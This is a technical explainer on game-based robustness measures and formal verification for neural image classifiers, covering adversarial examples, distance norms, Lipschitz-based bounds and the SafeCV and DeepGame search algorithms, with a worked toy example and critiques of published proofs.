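# Game-based robustness measures for neural classifiers and formal verification

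## Classifiers, small perturbations and the distance to a wrong answer

A neural classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, using numerical weights learned from examples. It might label a photograph of a road sign "stop". The classifier's robustness at a particular input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the label. Game-based robustness measures compute this size, or bounds on it, as the value of a game in which two players take turns choosing which part of the input to change and how. Researchers at Oxford and Liverpool began this work in 2017, and *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) extended it to bound the size from above and below.

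Formal verification is another way to study the same quantity. A verifier is a program that uses the network's weights to try to prove that no change below a stated size alters the label. Other researchers design the network itself so that each prediction comes with a guarantee. These approaches differ a good deal but share a few terms.

### Scores, labels and adversarial examples

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. The network computes a score for every class from this list, and the label is the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual extra step, a function called softmax that rescales the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so that people can read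 them as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, and therefore the label, but not the gaps between them, so a lead of 0.6 in raw scores is not equivalent to a lead of 0.6 in probabilities.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. They made barely visible changes to randomly chosen photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly. AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures in their figure as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065.

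Such changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. The same researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, which left them hardly readable, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy down to zero. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore reveals very little about its worst case.

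The phenomenon is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and demonstrations against spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding the gradient-based attack in 2013. It has persisted through several generations of networks, and *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, as still highly vulnerable.

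For measurement, a tighter definition uses a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original. An adversarial example is any input in the ball that the classifier labels differently from the original. The definition relies on the classifier's own label for the original, so if that label is wrong, a ball without adversarial examples is one in which the classifier is consistently wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a traffic-sign network that labelled the original input correctly, but switched from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" after a change of size 0.88.

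### What the distances measure

That 0.88 means nothing until one knows the ruler. Researchers in this field use four of them:

- L0 counts the entries that changed and ignores how far each one moved.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes over all entries.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. It is the ruler behind the 0.88.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single entry, however many entries changed.

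For the same change, L∞ is never larger than L2, and L2 is never larger than L1. The differences can be large in high dimensions. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 3,072 entries. Changing every entry by 8/255, a little over 3% of the full range, gives an L∞ distance of 0.031, an L2 distance of about 1.74 and an L1 distance of about 96. The usual benchmark limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models under limits of this kind, treats the L2 limit as the weaker threat.

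None of these distance measures matches human perception well. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this, but use three of them because earlier work did. The guarantees that Wu and colleagues prove also do not extend to L0, which they use only to compare their search with other researchers' attacks.

The maximum safe radius is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, so any smaller ball around the input contains no adversarial examples. Other authors call this distance the local robustness radius or the minimal adversarial distance. Wu and colleagues define it for one chosen wrong label at a time and within a search limit d. If there is no adversarial example within d, they set the value just above d.

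### A toy classifier with a known answer

A classifier small enough to solve by hand makes these definitions concrete. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and chooses between two classes:

- Class A always scores 0.6.
- Class B scores max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 0.7).
- Ties go to B.

max(0, ·) is the ReLU function, a standard building block of neural networks, so B's score is a network with a single unit. For the input (0.1, 0.2), x1 + 2·x2 equals 0.5, the expression inside the maximum is −0.2, B's score is 0, and the label is A.

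For the label to change, B must reach 0.6, which happens when x1 + 2·x2 rises by 0.8 to 1.3. The smallest change that achieves this depends on the norm. L1 adds the sizes of the two changes, and x2 has twice the effect of x1, so the smallest change raises x2 by 0.4 and leaves x1 alone. L∞ counts only the larger of the two changes, so the smallest change raises both entries by 0.8/3, or about 0.267. Under L2, the smallest change is perpendicular to the boundary, in the direction (1, 2). It raises x1 by 0.16 and x2 by 0.32, a distance of 0.8/√5, or about 0.358.

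The same method of dividing the shortfall by a suitable measure of the weights works for any straight boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the divisor for L∞ as the sum of the absolute weights (here 3) and for L1 as the largest of them (here 2). For L2 it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector (here √5), a case of a general formula in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). The L0 radius is 1, since changing one entry is enough.

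Ties go to B so that the point on the boundary is itself an adversarial example, at the minimum distance of 0.358. If ties went to A, there would be adversarial examples at distances arbitrarily close to 0.358 but none at exactly 0.358, so there would be no minimum.

The safe radius depends on the norm. A ball of radius 0.3 around (0.1, 0.2) is safe in L1 and L2 but unsafe in L∞.

### From a lead in score to a distance

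There is no such recipe for real networks, whose boundaries curve through thousands of dimensions. Szegedy and colleagues had already posed the exact problem of finding the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen label while keeping every pixel in range. They called the exact computation hard and used an approximation. A classifier's margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, and it can be computed directly from the scores. In the toy example, the margin is 0.6. But it is measured in units of score, so it does not directly give a radius, which is measured in units of input.

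The Lipschitz constant converts one into the other. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the bars on the right stand for the chosen distance. In words, the output never changes faster than L per unit of change in the input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, recall the textbook link to slopes: under L2, the smallest valid L for a differentiable function, on a domain without gaps or dents, is the greatest length that its gradient reaches. B's score in the toy is either flat or has slopes 1 and 2, so its constant is √5 in L2. In L1 it is 2 and in L∞ it is 3. Strictly, only the scores can have such a constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that the label itself jumps at the boundary, so "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier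 whose scores are Lipschitz.

Because A's score is constant, the margin shrinks no faster than B's score grows, which is at most √5 per unit of distance. The input must therefore move at least 0.6/√5, or about 0.268, to eliminate the margin of 0.6, so no adversarial example can be closer than that.

| Distance | Exact safe radius | Nearest adversarial example | Lipschitz constant of B's score | Radius guaranteed by margin and constant |
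|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.4 | (0.1, 0.6) | 2 | 0.3 |
| L2 | 0.8/√5 ≈ 0.358 | (0.26, 0.52) | √5 ≈ 2.236 | 0.6/√5 ≈ 0.268 |
| L∞ | 0.8/3 ≈ 0.267 | (0.367, 0.467) | 3 | 0.2 |

The guarantee is correct but a quarter too small in each row, because the Lipschitz argument assumes the steepest slope from the start. B's score stays at 0 while x1 + 2·x2 rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so an attacker gains nothing from that part of the perturbation.

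It can get worse. Luo and colleagues give a general formula for classifiers with any number of classes, in which L bounds the whole list of scores at once and p is the number in the name of the distance:

guaranteed radius = margin / (2^(1 − 1/p) · L).

The extra factor allows for the winning score to fall while a rival's rises. In the toy example, A's score never changes, so the factor needlessly lowers the guaranteed L2 radius from 0.268 to 0.6/√10, or about 0.190. The true value is 0.358, and the classifier and input are the same in both calculations.

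Underestimating a Lipschitz constant is more dangerous than overestimating it. An overestimate is still a valid constant and only reduces the certified radius, whereas an underestimate gives a false guarantee. If the toy example's L2 constant were estimated as 1.5, the same division would certify a radius of 0.4, even though there is an adversarial example well inside that radius.

### Attacks, proofs and what lies between them

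Suppose an attack finds the point (0.1, 0.6), which the classifier assigns to B. Its L2 distance from the input is 0.4, so the safe radius is at most 0.4. The attack gives only an upper bound because it doesn't check the rest of the ball, which may contain a closer adversarial example and here does. A proof that a ball contains no adversarial example gives a lower bound, since the safe radius is at least that of the ball and may be larger. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) likewise distinguishes the exact radius from its lower and upper bounds. The attack and the Lipschitz argument alone would show that the toy classifier's L2 safe radius lies between 0.268 and 0.4.

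A failed attack does not establish a bound on the distance to a misclassified input, though people have often treated it as if it did. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the defended networks, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed because they were weak. NIST describes a history of defences that stronger attacks later broke.

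A verifier takes a network, an input and a ball, and checks whether the label is constant on that ball, which is a narrower question than finding the radius. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes three possible results: a proof that the label is constant, a counterexample, or an inconclusive answer. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample, given enough time.

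Definitions of "complete" vary. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a verifier is complete if it returns "true" for every true property, while Brau and colleagues require it to produce a counterexample whenever one exists. Szász and colleagues note that under their definition even an ordinary attack is complete if it reports "true" whenever it finds nothing, because it then approves every safe ball. It also approves some unsafe ones, so it is not sound, and a safety claim requires soundness.

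Conversely, the Lipschitz argument is sound but incomplete. In the toy example, it is inconclusive for the L2 ball of radius 0.3 because 0.3 exceeds 0.268, although the ball is in fact safe. A verifier that is both sound and complete would decide such cases, and Brau and colleagues observe that repeated calls to one can narrow down the radius itself. Suppose the search starts with the interval from 0.268 to 0.4. The verifier proves that the ball at the midpoint, 0.334, is safe, then returns a counterexample at the next midpoint, 0.367. These two calls reduce the uncertainty from 0.132 to 0.033.

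### Three things called a game

The word "game" has several meanings in this literature. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats training as a min-max game. An inner step looks for the perturbation of each training image that most increases the network's error, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Computers can only approximate the inner step, so this "adversarial training" carries no guarantee, as Brau and colleagues stress, but it does help. In Bunzel's comparison for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit, the most robust model correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks. The best ordinary classifier correctly labels 99.5% of unaltered images.

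Another group of researchers uses cooperative game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features of an input. Wu and colleagues also call one of their games cooperative, but that game is a search through possible changes to one input, with the network held fixed. One player picks a group of pixels, the other alters them, and the outcome is a distance rather than a division of credit.

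## The case for treating the search as a cooperative game

An attacker has to choose which of several thousand pixel values to change. In 2017 most attacks did this by computing how strongly each of the network's scores responds to each pixel, which requires access to the network's internals. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a method that needs only the network's outputs. Methods for finding the parts of a picture that stand out are older than today's deep networks, and they expected a classifier to be most vulnerable in those same parts. At each step of their search, one player chooses where to change the picture and the other chooses how to change it.

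### From keypoints to a game

The researchers used SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, to find the parts of the picture that stand out. SIFT blurs the picture to several degrees and marks keypoints, which are spots that stay lighter or darker than everything around them. Each keypoint has a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how persistently it appears across the levels of blur. Because keypoints alone do not cover every pixel, the researchers centred a bell-shaped distribution on each one, made it as wide as the keypoint's size and weighted it by response strength. Pixels near strong keypoints are therefore more likely to be selected than distant ones.

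Player I picks a keypoint, then Player II picks pixels and whether to brighten or darken them. The image changes accordingly, and Player I moves again. Player I always tries to reach a wrong label at the smallest possible distance. Player II may share that aim, oppose it, or act as "nature" and draw pixels at random from the distribution. In the experiments with SafeCV, the program developed in this work, Player II cooperated, and each move pushed one pixel to an extreme value.

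SafeCV worked well as an attack. It was tested on the winning network from a competition to read traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures. It changed the network's output by altering 4.85 of the 37,632 input numbers on average, in about a third of a second per picture. It also made the network label as green all 500 test pictures that the network had not already labelled green, with 3.23 changes on average. On handwritten digits, with a minute per picture, SafeCV needed 14.1 changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which, unlike SafeCV, uses the network's gradients, needed 8.5, and two versions of an older gradient-based attack needed 17 and 20.

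Wicker and colleagues also proved that if the players' steps are small enough and a fully explored game finds no error within a distance d, then no error exists within d. They required τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where τ is the step size, ħ is a Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs with different labels. But ℓ is zero for any network whose scores vary continuously, because two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and the network's confidence in the first input's label is then almost the same for both. The condition therefore allows only steps of size zero. The researchers suggested estimating ℓ from the training and test pictures, but that gives a positive number only because ordinary pictures rarely sit right on a boundary.

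The proof also wrongly assumes that every input lies within an L1 distance of τ/2 from some point the players can reach. This is true on a line, but the centre of a square cell of side τ is τ/2 away from each corner along both axes, so its L1 distance from each corner is τ.

Wu and colleagues, including all three of the original researchers, fixed both faults in 2018 with a new program, DeepGame (journal version 2020). They dropped the nature player, gave the option of opposing to Player I instead of Player II, and replaced the single global gap ℓ with the margin at each point of the search.

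### The moves and the value

DeepGame starts from a partition of the input's entries into blocks, which Wu and colleagues call features. Player I names a feature, then Player II picks one entry in it and moves that entry up or down by τ, stopping at 0 or 1 if the step would leave the permitted range. The players keep taking turns until the altered input receives the target wrong label or is further than the search limit d from the original. The outcome of a play is the distance between the original and final inputs, which both players try to minimize in the cooperative game.

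The players can reach the inputs whose entries each differ from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ. These inputs form a regular grid around the original, called the τ-grid. Wu and colleagues prove that the value of the game, meaning the outcome under best play by both sides, equals R(τ), the distance from the original input to the nearest grid point with the wrong label. The maximum safe radius R cannot exceed R(τ), because every misclassified grid point is a misclassified input.

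The toy classifier shows the difference between the two. From the input (0.1, 0.2), the label changes once x1 + 2·x2 has risen by 0.8. With τ = 0.1, each step in x1 adds 0.1 to this sum and each step in x2 adds 0.2. Four steps in x2 change the label at an L2 distance of 0.4. Two steps in x1 and three in x2 also change it, at a distance of 0.1·√13, or about 0.361, which is the shortest that any combination of steps can achieve. If x1 and x2 are separate features, Player I chooses x1 twice and x2 three times, in any order, and the game ends at (0.3, 0.5). The true nearest error is off the grid at (0.26, 0.52), at a distance of about 0.358.

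### From grid points to every input

So far the game has produced an upper bound, like any attack. The central theorem of Wu and colleagues, their Theorem 1, is meant to supply the lower bound as well. It starts from the geometry of a grid cell. In n dimensions, opposite corners of a cell are

d(k, τ) = n^(1/k) · τ

apart, where k is the number in the name of the distance. That comes to nτ in L1, √n·τ in L2 and simply τ in L∞. No input in the cell is further than half of this diagonal from its nearest corner.

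The Lipschitz constants now come in. Suppose the network labels a corner A with margin g, and each class c has a constant ħ_c. Moving away from the corner can lower A's score by at most ħ_A per unit of distance and raise class c's score by at most ħ_c, so A's lead over c shrinks by at most ħ_A + ħ_c. The label therefore stays the same within half a diagonal of the corner if

g ≥ ½ · d(k, τ) · max over c of (ħ_A + ħ_c).

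A grid point that passes this test can stand in for all the inputs around it. If any of them had the wrong label, the grid point would have it too.

Suppose next that every grid point in the searched ball passes, and consider the nearest adversarial example, at distance R. Some grid point lies within half a diagonal of it. That grid point must also be an error, and its distance from the original is at most R + ½d(k, τ). Hence

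R(τ) − ½·d(k, τ) ≤ R ≤ R(τ).

In the toy example, half the diagonal of a grid cell is 0.1·√2/2, or 0.071. The nearest grid error is at 0.361, so by the theorem, the safe radius would lie between 0.290 and 0.361. The true value, 0.358, is in that range and only 0.003 below the grid's estimate.

A steeper network needs a finer grid, so the number of grid points grows with the Lipschitz constant. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), states this relation correctly, whereas the 2018 article reverses it. The growth is also faster than "proportional" suggests. Doubling the constant halves the permitted τ, which doubles the number of points along each input dimension and so multiplies the total by 2ⁿ for an n-dimensional input.

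### The premise fails at the boundary

The toy example's answer agrees with the theorem, but the theorem does not prove it, because some grid points do not meet its condition. Wu and colleagues do not apply the condition to a worked example, but it is easy to check here. A's score never changes, so its constant contributes nothing, and B's constant is √5. Half the diagonal of a grid cell is 0.707τ, so a grid point needs a margin of at least 0.707τ × √5, or about 1.58τ.

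Grid points near the boundary don't have the required margin. On the grid, x1 + 2·x2 changes in multiples of τ, and above the flat stretch the margin falls by the same amount, so the last correct grid points before the boundary have a margin of at most τ. At (0.2, 0.5), for example, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5, so the margin is 0.1, but the test needs 0.158. A finer grid does not help, because the available and required margins shrink together. Changing the norm does not help either, because the requirement is 2τ in L1 and 1.5τ in L∞, both more than τ. In this example, no choice of τ satisfies the theorem's condition once the searched ball contains a grid error.

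The toy example's result holds for any network in L1 and L2 with two or more dimensions. If the searched ball contains a grid error, any path of single grid steps from the original input to that error must include a correct grid point next to a misclassified one, at distance τ. If both points passed the test, each would fix the label of everything within half a grid cell's diagonal. That distance is longer than τ/2, so the midpoint between them would need two different labels. At least one of the two points must therefore fail the test.

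Exempting the grid errors from the test does not help for images, even though the argument only needs the correct grid points to guarantee the label around them. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so half the L2 diagonal of a grid cell is 14τ. A correct grid point would have to guarantee its label out to that distance, but its neighbour at a distance of τ already has a different label. In L∞ the regions around neighbouring points only touch, so this general argument does not apply, but the toy example still fails there.

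In L1 and L2, therefore, the theorem can apply only when the searched grid contains no error. When it does apply, the ball is safe and there is no distance to estimate. Wicker and colleagues first stated their guarantee in this form, which is worth keeping.

### A smaller ball

The argument can be repaired by checking only whether the ball of a chosen radius r is safe, so that the condition need not hold across the boundary. Every input in the ball is within half a diagonal, ½d(k, τ), of a grid point, and that grid point is within r + ½d(k, τ) of the original input. If all grid points within that distance have the original label and pass the margin test, the ball contains no adversarial example. The largest radius this method can prove safe is the distance from the original input to the nearest grid point that fails either condition, minus half a diagonal.

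This version uses only ideas from Wu and colleagues, though they do not give it themselves. It also closes a small gap in their covering argument. They assume that the grid points inside a ball cover the whole ball, but an input near the surface can have its nearest grid point outside. Extending the check beyond the surface by half the diagonal of a grid cell covers those inputs.

With τ = 0.1, the nearest failing grid point is (0.2, 0.5), at distance 0.316. Subtracting 0.071 leaves a proved radius of 0.246. With τ = 0.01, the nearest failing grid point is (0.25, 0.52), at distance 0.3534, and subtracting 0.0071 leaves a proved radius of 0.346.

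| Grid spacing τ | Nearest grid error (upper bound) | Radius proved safe (lower bound) | Grid points to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.361 | 0.246 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.358 | 0.346 | about 2,200 |
| 0.001 | 0.358 | 0.357 | about 220,000 |

The coarse grid in the first row takes 22 evaluations but guarantees less than a single evaluation would, since dividing the original input's margin by the Lipschitz constant already guarantees 0.268. The finer grids do better because they can use the flat stretch in B's score, which the single division doesn't take into account. For any network with continuous scores, the bounds also converge as τ shrinks. In any ball whose radius is less than the distance to the nearest error, the margin has a positive minimum, and a small enough τ brings the requirement below it.

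The last column shows how the number of points grows. Each tenfold refinement multiplies it by 100 in two dimensions, and by 10 to the power n in n dimensions.

A uniform grid is also wasteful, since it puts as many points where the lead is 0.6 as where it is nearly gone. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of covering to check that a controller keeps a system stable, but avoids this waste by using boxes of different sizes. The value at a box's midpoint, minus a Lipschitz constant times the box's size, bounds the function from below over the whole box. The method uses branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. A second version also uses the slope at the midpoint, and its error shrinks with the square of the box's size instead of the size itself.

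### Upper bounds from random play

A real picture has too many grid points around it to list, so DeepGame explores the game one play at a time. For upper bounds it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in board game programs. It keeps a partial tree of positions, with the original input at the root. In each round it walks down the tree to a position it has not yet expanded, adds the possible next moves, and plays each one to the end with random choices for both players. It then passes the results back up to the root.

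The walk down has to balance two needs, returning to moves that have gone well and trying moves it knows little about. Wu and colleagues give each move the weight

d · n/r + √(2 · ln N / n),

where n is the number of visits to the move, r is the sum of the distances at which its plays ended, N is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and d is the search limit. Since r/n is an average distance, the first term is large for moves whose plays ended close to the original input. The second is large for moves with few visits. The program then draws the next move at random, in proportion to the weights.

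Suppose d is 1 and the program has visited a position 50 times. One move from it has 10 visits and an average distance of 0.5, so its weight is 2 + 0.88 = 2.88. Another has 2 visits and an average distance of 0.8, so its weight is 1.25 + 1.98 = 3.23. The second move looks worse so far, but the program is a little more likely to try it next.

Each position in the tree also stores the best input found below it. SafeCV committed to a move after a fixed amount of search and continued from there. DeepGame keeps the original input at the root, so an early mistake does not confine the later search. If the program explored the whole tree, it would be certain to find the nearest grid error. In practice, it stops when time runs out or after many rounds without improvement.

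The resulting upper bound holds for any grid spacing and does not require a Lipschitz constant. As with any attack, though, a long run without improvement is not evidence that the search has found the closest adversarial example.

### Lower bounds from A*

For the other side, DeepGame uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached and always expands the one with the lowest estimated total distance, which is the distance so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. If that estimate is never too high, it is called admissible, and A* cannot miss a shorter path. As their estimate, Wu and colleagues use the margin at the current position divided by the largest sum ħ_A + ħ_c, which is the familiar guaranteed radius applied to an altered input.

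The guess tends to be low. *LEVIS* (2024) compares radii from an exact solver with a bound of this type, on networks trained to solve a power-grid scheduling problem. The exact radius was about 2.2 times the bound in L2, 3.6 times in L∞ and almost 10 times in L1. A low guess is still safe, but it gives A* little help in choosing between positions, so the algorithm expands many more of them.

In L2, the estimated total distance can be too high. The guess is a lower bound on the distance from the current position to an error, but the game's score is the distance from the original input to that error, and straight-line distances do not add up along a path with corners. In the toy example, raising x2 by one step leads to (0.1, 0.3). The distance so far is 0.1, the margin is still 0.6, and the guess is 0.268, so the estimated total is 0.368. Yet from there the players can reach an error at (0.3,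 0.5), which is only 0.361 from the original input. The estimate is therefore not admissible for the game's score. A* still returns the right grid point in this example, but the proof that it must do so no longer holds. In L1, the distances of successive steps do add up, as long as no step undoes another, so the argument is sound.

This also affects how DeepGame reports progress. When the program has explored all positions up to a given depth without finding an error, it records the distance at that depth as the lower bound on the game's value. Wu and colleagues justify this by stating that all positions at one depth are equally far from the original, which is not true in L2. Five steps in a single entry cover a distance of 5τ, while five steps in five different entries cover only 2.2τ. The valid lower bound in L2 is the smallest distance an unexplored position could have, which for pictures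 grows only with the square root of the depth. A completed search to depth 100 would rule out grid errors closer than about 10τ.

Even then, the bound applies only to grid errors. Extending it to every input still requires testing the margin at the grid points and subtracting half a diagonal.

Without the safety requirement, A* also makes a good attack. Wu and colleagues multiply the guess by a constant so that it becomes too high, which drives the algorithm toward positions where the margin is small. On 1,000 pictures from each of two test sets, this version changed an average of 6.11 pixels for handwritten digits and 2.86 for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 7.07 and 3.52, and SafeCV changed 27.96 and 9.19. Of the six programs compared, only L0-TRE, written by some of the same researchers, did better on either set, with 2.62 pixels on CIFAR-10. SafeCV's 27.96 is about twice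 the 14.1 that Wicker and colleagues had reported for digits on a different network, so these averages depend heavily on the test conditions as well as on the programs.

### What the approach has in its favour

Wu and colleagues claim two main advantages over the verification methods of the time. One is that both bounds improve while the program runs. FastLin and CROWN, two methods that follow the range of possible values through the network layer by layer, compute a lower bound once and cannot improve it with more time. DeepGame is an anytime algorithm, so one can stop it at any moment and keep the best bounds so far. This matters to someone with limited computing time, who would otherwise not know whether a few more hours might help. The advantage is real in principle, and it still holds under the repaired argument, provided that one refines the grid as well as searching it further. Wu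 and colleagues also write that DeepGame can reach the exact safe radius. For a fixed τ that claim is too strong, since even their own theorem leaves an error of half a diagonal.

The other advantage is that the program can compute the upper bound without access to the network's weights. It only sends inputs to the network and reads the scores, so it can handle any architecture, including one whose owner will not disclose it. The lower bound also requires Lipschitz constants, which Wu and colleagues assume are supplied. The tools they name for computing them include FastLin and CROWN, which require the weights. The theory holds with a loose constant, but a loose constant requires a finer grid and weakens the A* heuristic.

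### Two players with one goal

A sceptic could correctly object that two players who want the same thing are mathematically just one searcher. The features divide up the entries without overlap, so choosing a feature and then an entry in it is equivalent to choosing the entry directly. The pair can therefore make exactly the same changes as a single searcher, and the value of the game is the same with ten features, with one feature for the whole picture, or with a separate feature for each pixel. The theorem that the game's value equals the smallest distance to a grid error also implies this, because that distance doesn't depend on turns or features.

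The players also contribute nothing to the guarantee, which depends only on the grid and the Lipschitz constants. The A* search hardly uses them either. When it expands a position, it tries both directions for every entry of every feature, so the partition into features doesn't affect which positions it adds.

Dividing each move into two choices can help random play. A digit image with 784 pixels allows up to 1,568 single steps, too many to learn about one at a time. With ten features there are only ten first choices, and a few dozen plays give a rough estimate of which regions lead to nearby errors. This works if the features group the important pixels together. Wicker and colleagues relied on SIFT for this grouping. Wu and colleagues also ranked pixels by how strongly each affects the network's output, which measures a pixel's importance to the network more directly but requires many extra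 queries. The published comparisons with other attacks do not show how much the features contribute, because those attacks also differ from the game in other ways.

Treating the search as a game makes some existing game theory applicable. For instance, Wu and colleagues show that Player I can play optimally by choosing a fixed move for each position, without randomness and regardless of earlier moves. This is unsurprising for a plain search but useful when the players have opposing goals, and allowing for opposing goals is the best reason to set the problem up as a game. If Player I tries to avoid an error while Player II still looks for the nearest one, the same positions and moves define a different quantity, which depends on the features and can't be expressed as a single searcher's minimum.

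## The case for scoring features by a competitive game

In the competitive game, Player I decides which part of the input may change and tries to keep Player II from reaching an error. The game's value, which Wu and colleagues call feature robustness, is the distance the input must move to reach an error despite Player I's choices.

The idea comes from how people look at things. A driver reading a road sign ignores the trees behind it. Wu's thesis argues that a network should recognise a "go right or straight" sign even with a laughing emoji stuck on it, and certainly with one beside it. Yet some well-trained networks in Wu's experiments responded more to background pixels than to the main object. The maximum safe radius cannot show this because it is a single number for the whole image.

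### Dividing the picture

Wu and colleagues illustrate three ways to partition a picture into features. The first uses a saliency map, which records how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel. The program ranks the pixels by this response and divides them into groups in that order, so Feature 1 holds the most influential pixels and the last feature holds the least influential. The pixels in a group need not be adjacent.

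The SIFT keypoints that Wicker and colleagues used depend only on the image. Shifting, resizing or rotating the image has little effect on which keypoints SIFT finds. The keypoints' bell-shaped distributions overlap, so a strict partition also needs a rule that assigns each pixel to one keypoint.

Superpixels are clusters of pixels with similar colours. The k-means algorithm finds them by assigning each pixel to the nearest of k cluster centres, moving each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeating. Like SIFT, this method does not use the classifier.

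### Feature robustness

Wu and colleagues define feature robustness by a recursion. If F(x) is the score at input x, then

F(x) = max over features λ of min over x′ of ( ‖x − x′‖ + F(x′) ),

where x′ differs from x only inside λ, and F is 0 at an adversarial example. Player I names a feature, Player II changes entries inside it, and the score is the length of that change plus whatever distance remains. If no change inside λ produces an error within the search limit d, that feature counts as having a value just above d.

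A simpler version finds, for each feature, the nearest error reachable by changing only that feature. The distance to that error is the feature's radius, and the score is the largest radius.

The two versions give the same number. Player II can always move directly to the nearest error in the named feature, so F cannot exceed the largest radius. Player I can keep naming the feature with that radius. Any series of moves within that feature is at least as long as the straight line to its end point, so F cannot be smaller than the largest radius.

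Wu and colleagues illustrate the score with a picture of a cat, counting changed pixels for simplicity. The nearest adversarial example changes two pixels. If all changes must stay in one feature, an error takes three pixels in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat and five in the grass. Feature robustness is therefore 5, as long as the search goes that far. What this means depends on the search limit d and on the budget, which is the total change an attacker may make:

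| Search limit | Budget | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | not needed | A robust feature exists: no change confined to the grass causes an error within the limit |
| 10 | 7 | All features are fragile: each one contains an error within the budget |
| 10 | 4 | Errors are controllable: they exist within the budget, but not if changes stay in the grass |

In both the top and bottom rows, the grass is safe against changes of up to four pixels. The rows differ only because the longer search also found the error at five, so a feature labelled "robust" is robust only up to the chosen limit.

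Feature robustness is never below the maximum safe radius, because an adversarial example that changes only one feature is still an adversarial example for the whole image. The two measures are equal when the whole image is treated as a single feature.

This also limits what the individual radii can guarantee. Wu's thesis points out that if the least robust feature is safe against changes of a certain size, so is every other feature, but this holds only for changes confined to one feature. The weakest features of the cat picture have a radius of 3, yet changing two pixels is enough to change the classification when the pixels may lie in different features.

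The toy classifier behaves the same way. If x1 and x2 are separate features and the starting point is (0.1, 0.2), changing the label requires raising x1 alone by 0.8, to 0.9, or x2 alone by 0.4, to 0.6. Feature robustness is therefore 0.8. This value is the same in L1, L2 and L∞ because only one entry changes. The L2 safe radius is 0.358. With a budget of 0.5, errors are controllable by allowing changes only in x1.

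At (0.3, 0.1), x1 + 2·x2 is again 0.5, but raising x1 to its maximum of 1 brings the sum only to 1.2. The label changes at 1.3, so x1 is a robust feature here at any search limit.

Calling a feature "controllable" assumes that somebody can confine the changes to it. An attacker free to choose would leave the grass alone and change the sky, the cat or a mixture of features. The maximum describes the most resistant part of the picture. It may help to explain what a network relies on, but it is a poor guide to how easily an attacker could fool the network.

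### Bounds and alpha-beta pruning

An upper bound on the largest radius requires finding an error in every feature, while a lower bound requires a proof about only one feature. Wu and colleagues look for upper bounds with Monte Carlo tree search, as in the cooperative game, and for lower bounds with alpha-beta pruning, a standard method in chess programs.

Alpha-beta pruning keeps two numbers as it explores the tree. Alpha is the highest value Player I can already secure. Beta is the lowest value Player II can hold Player I to in the current branch. Once beta is no higher than alpha, Player I has no reason to enter that branch, so the program skips the rest of it.

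Suppose the program searches x1 first in the toy example. The nearest error is at 0.8, so alpha becomes 0.8. If the program then finds an error in x2 at 0.5, x2 can't be the feature with the largest radius, so the program can stop searching it before finding its nearest error, at 0.4. In the opposite order, alpha would be 0.4 after x2, and the program would still have to search x1 all the way to 0.8. In the cat picture, starting with the grass would let the program drop each of the other features at its first error of five pixels or fewer.

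Alpha-beta pruning reduces the search without changing its result, but the remaining tree is still too large to search in full. Wu estimates that the game tree for small images such as those in CIFAR-10 has roughly 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, positions. Even with the best possible move ordering, pruning would reduce that only to about its square root, 10³⁰. DeepGame therefore searches to increasing depths and reports a lower bound along the way, as it does with A*.

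These lower bounds have the same faults as those from A*, and the condition from Theorem 1 meant to extend them to all inputs also fails at the boundary here.

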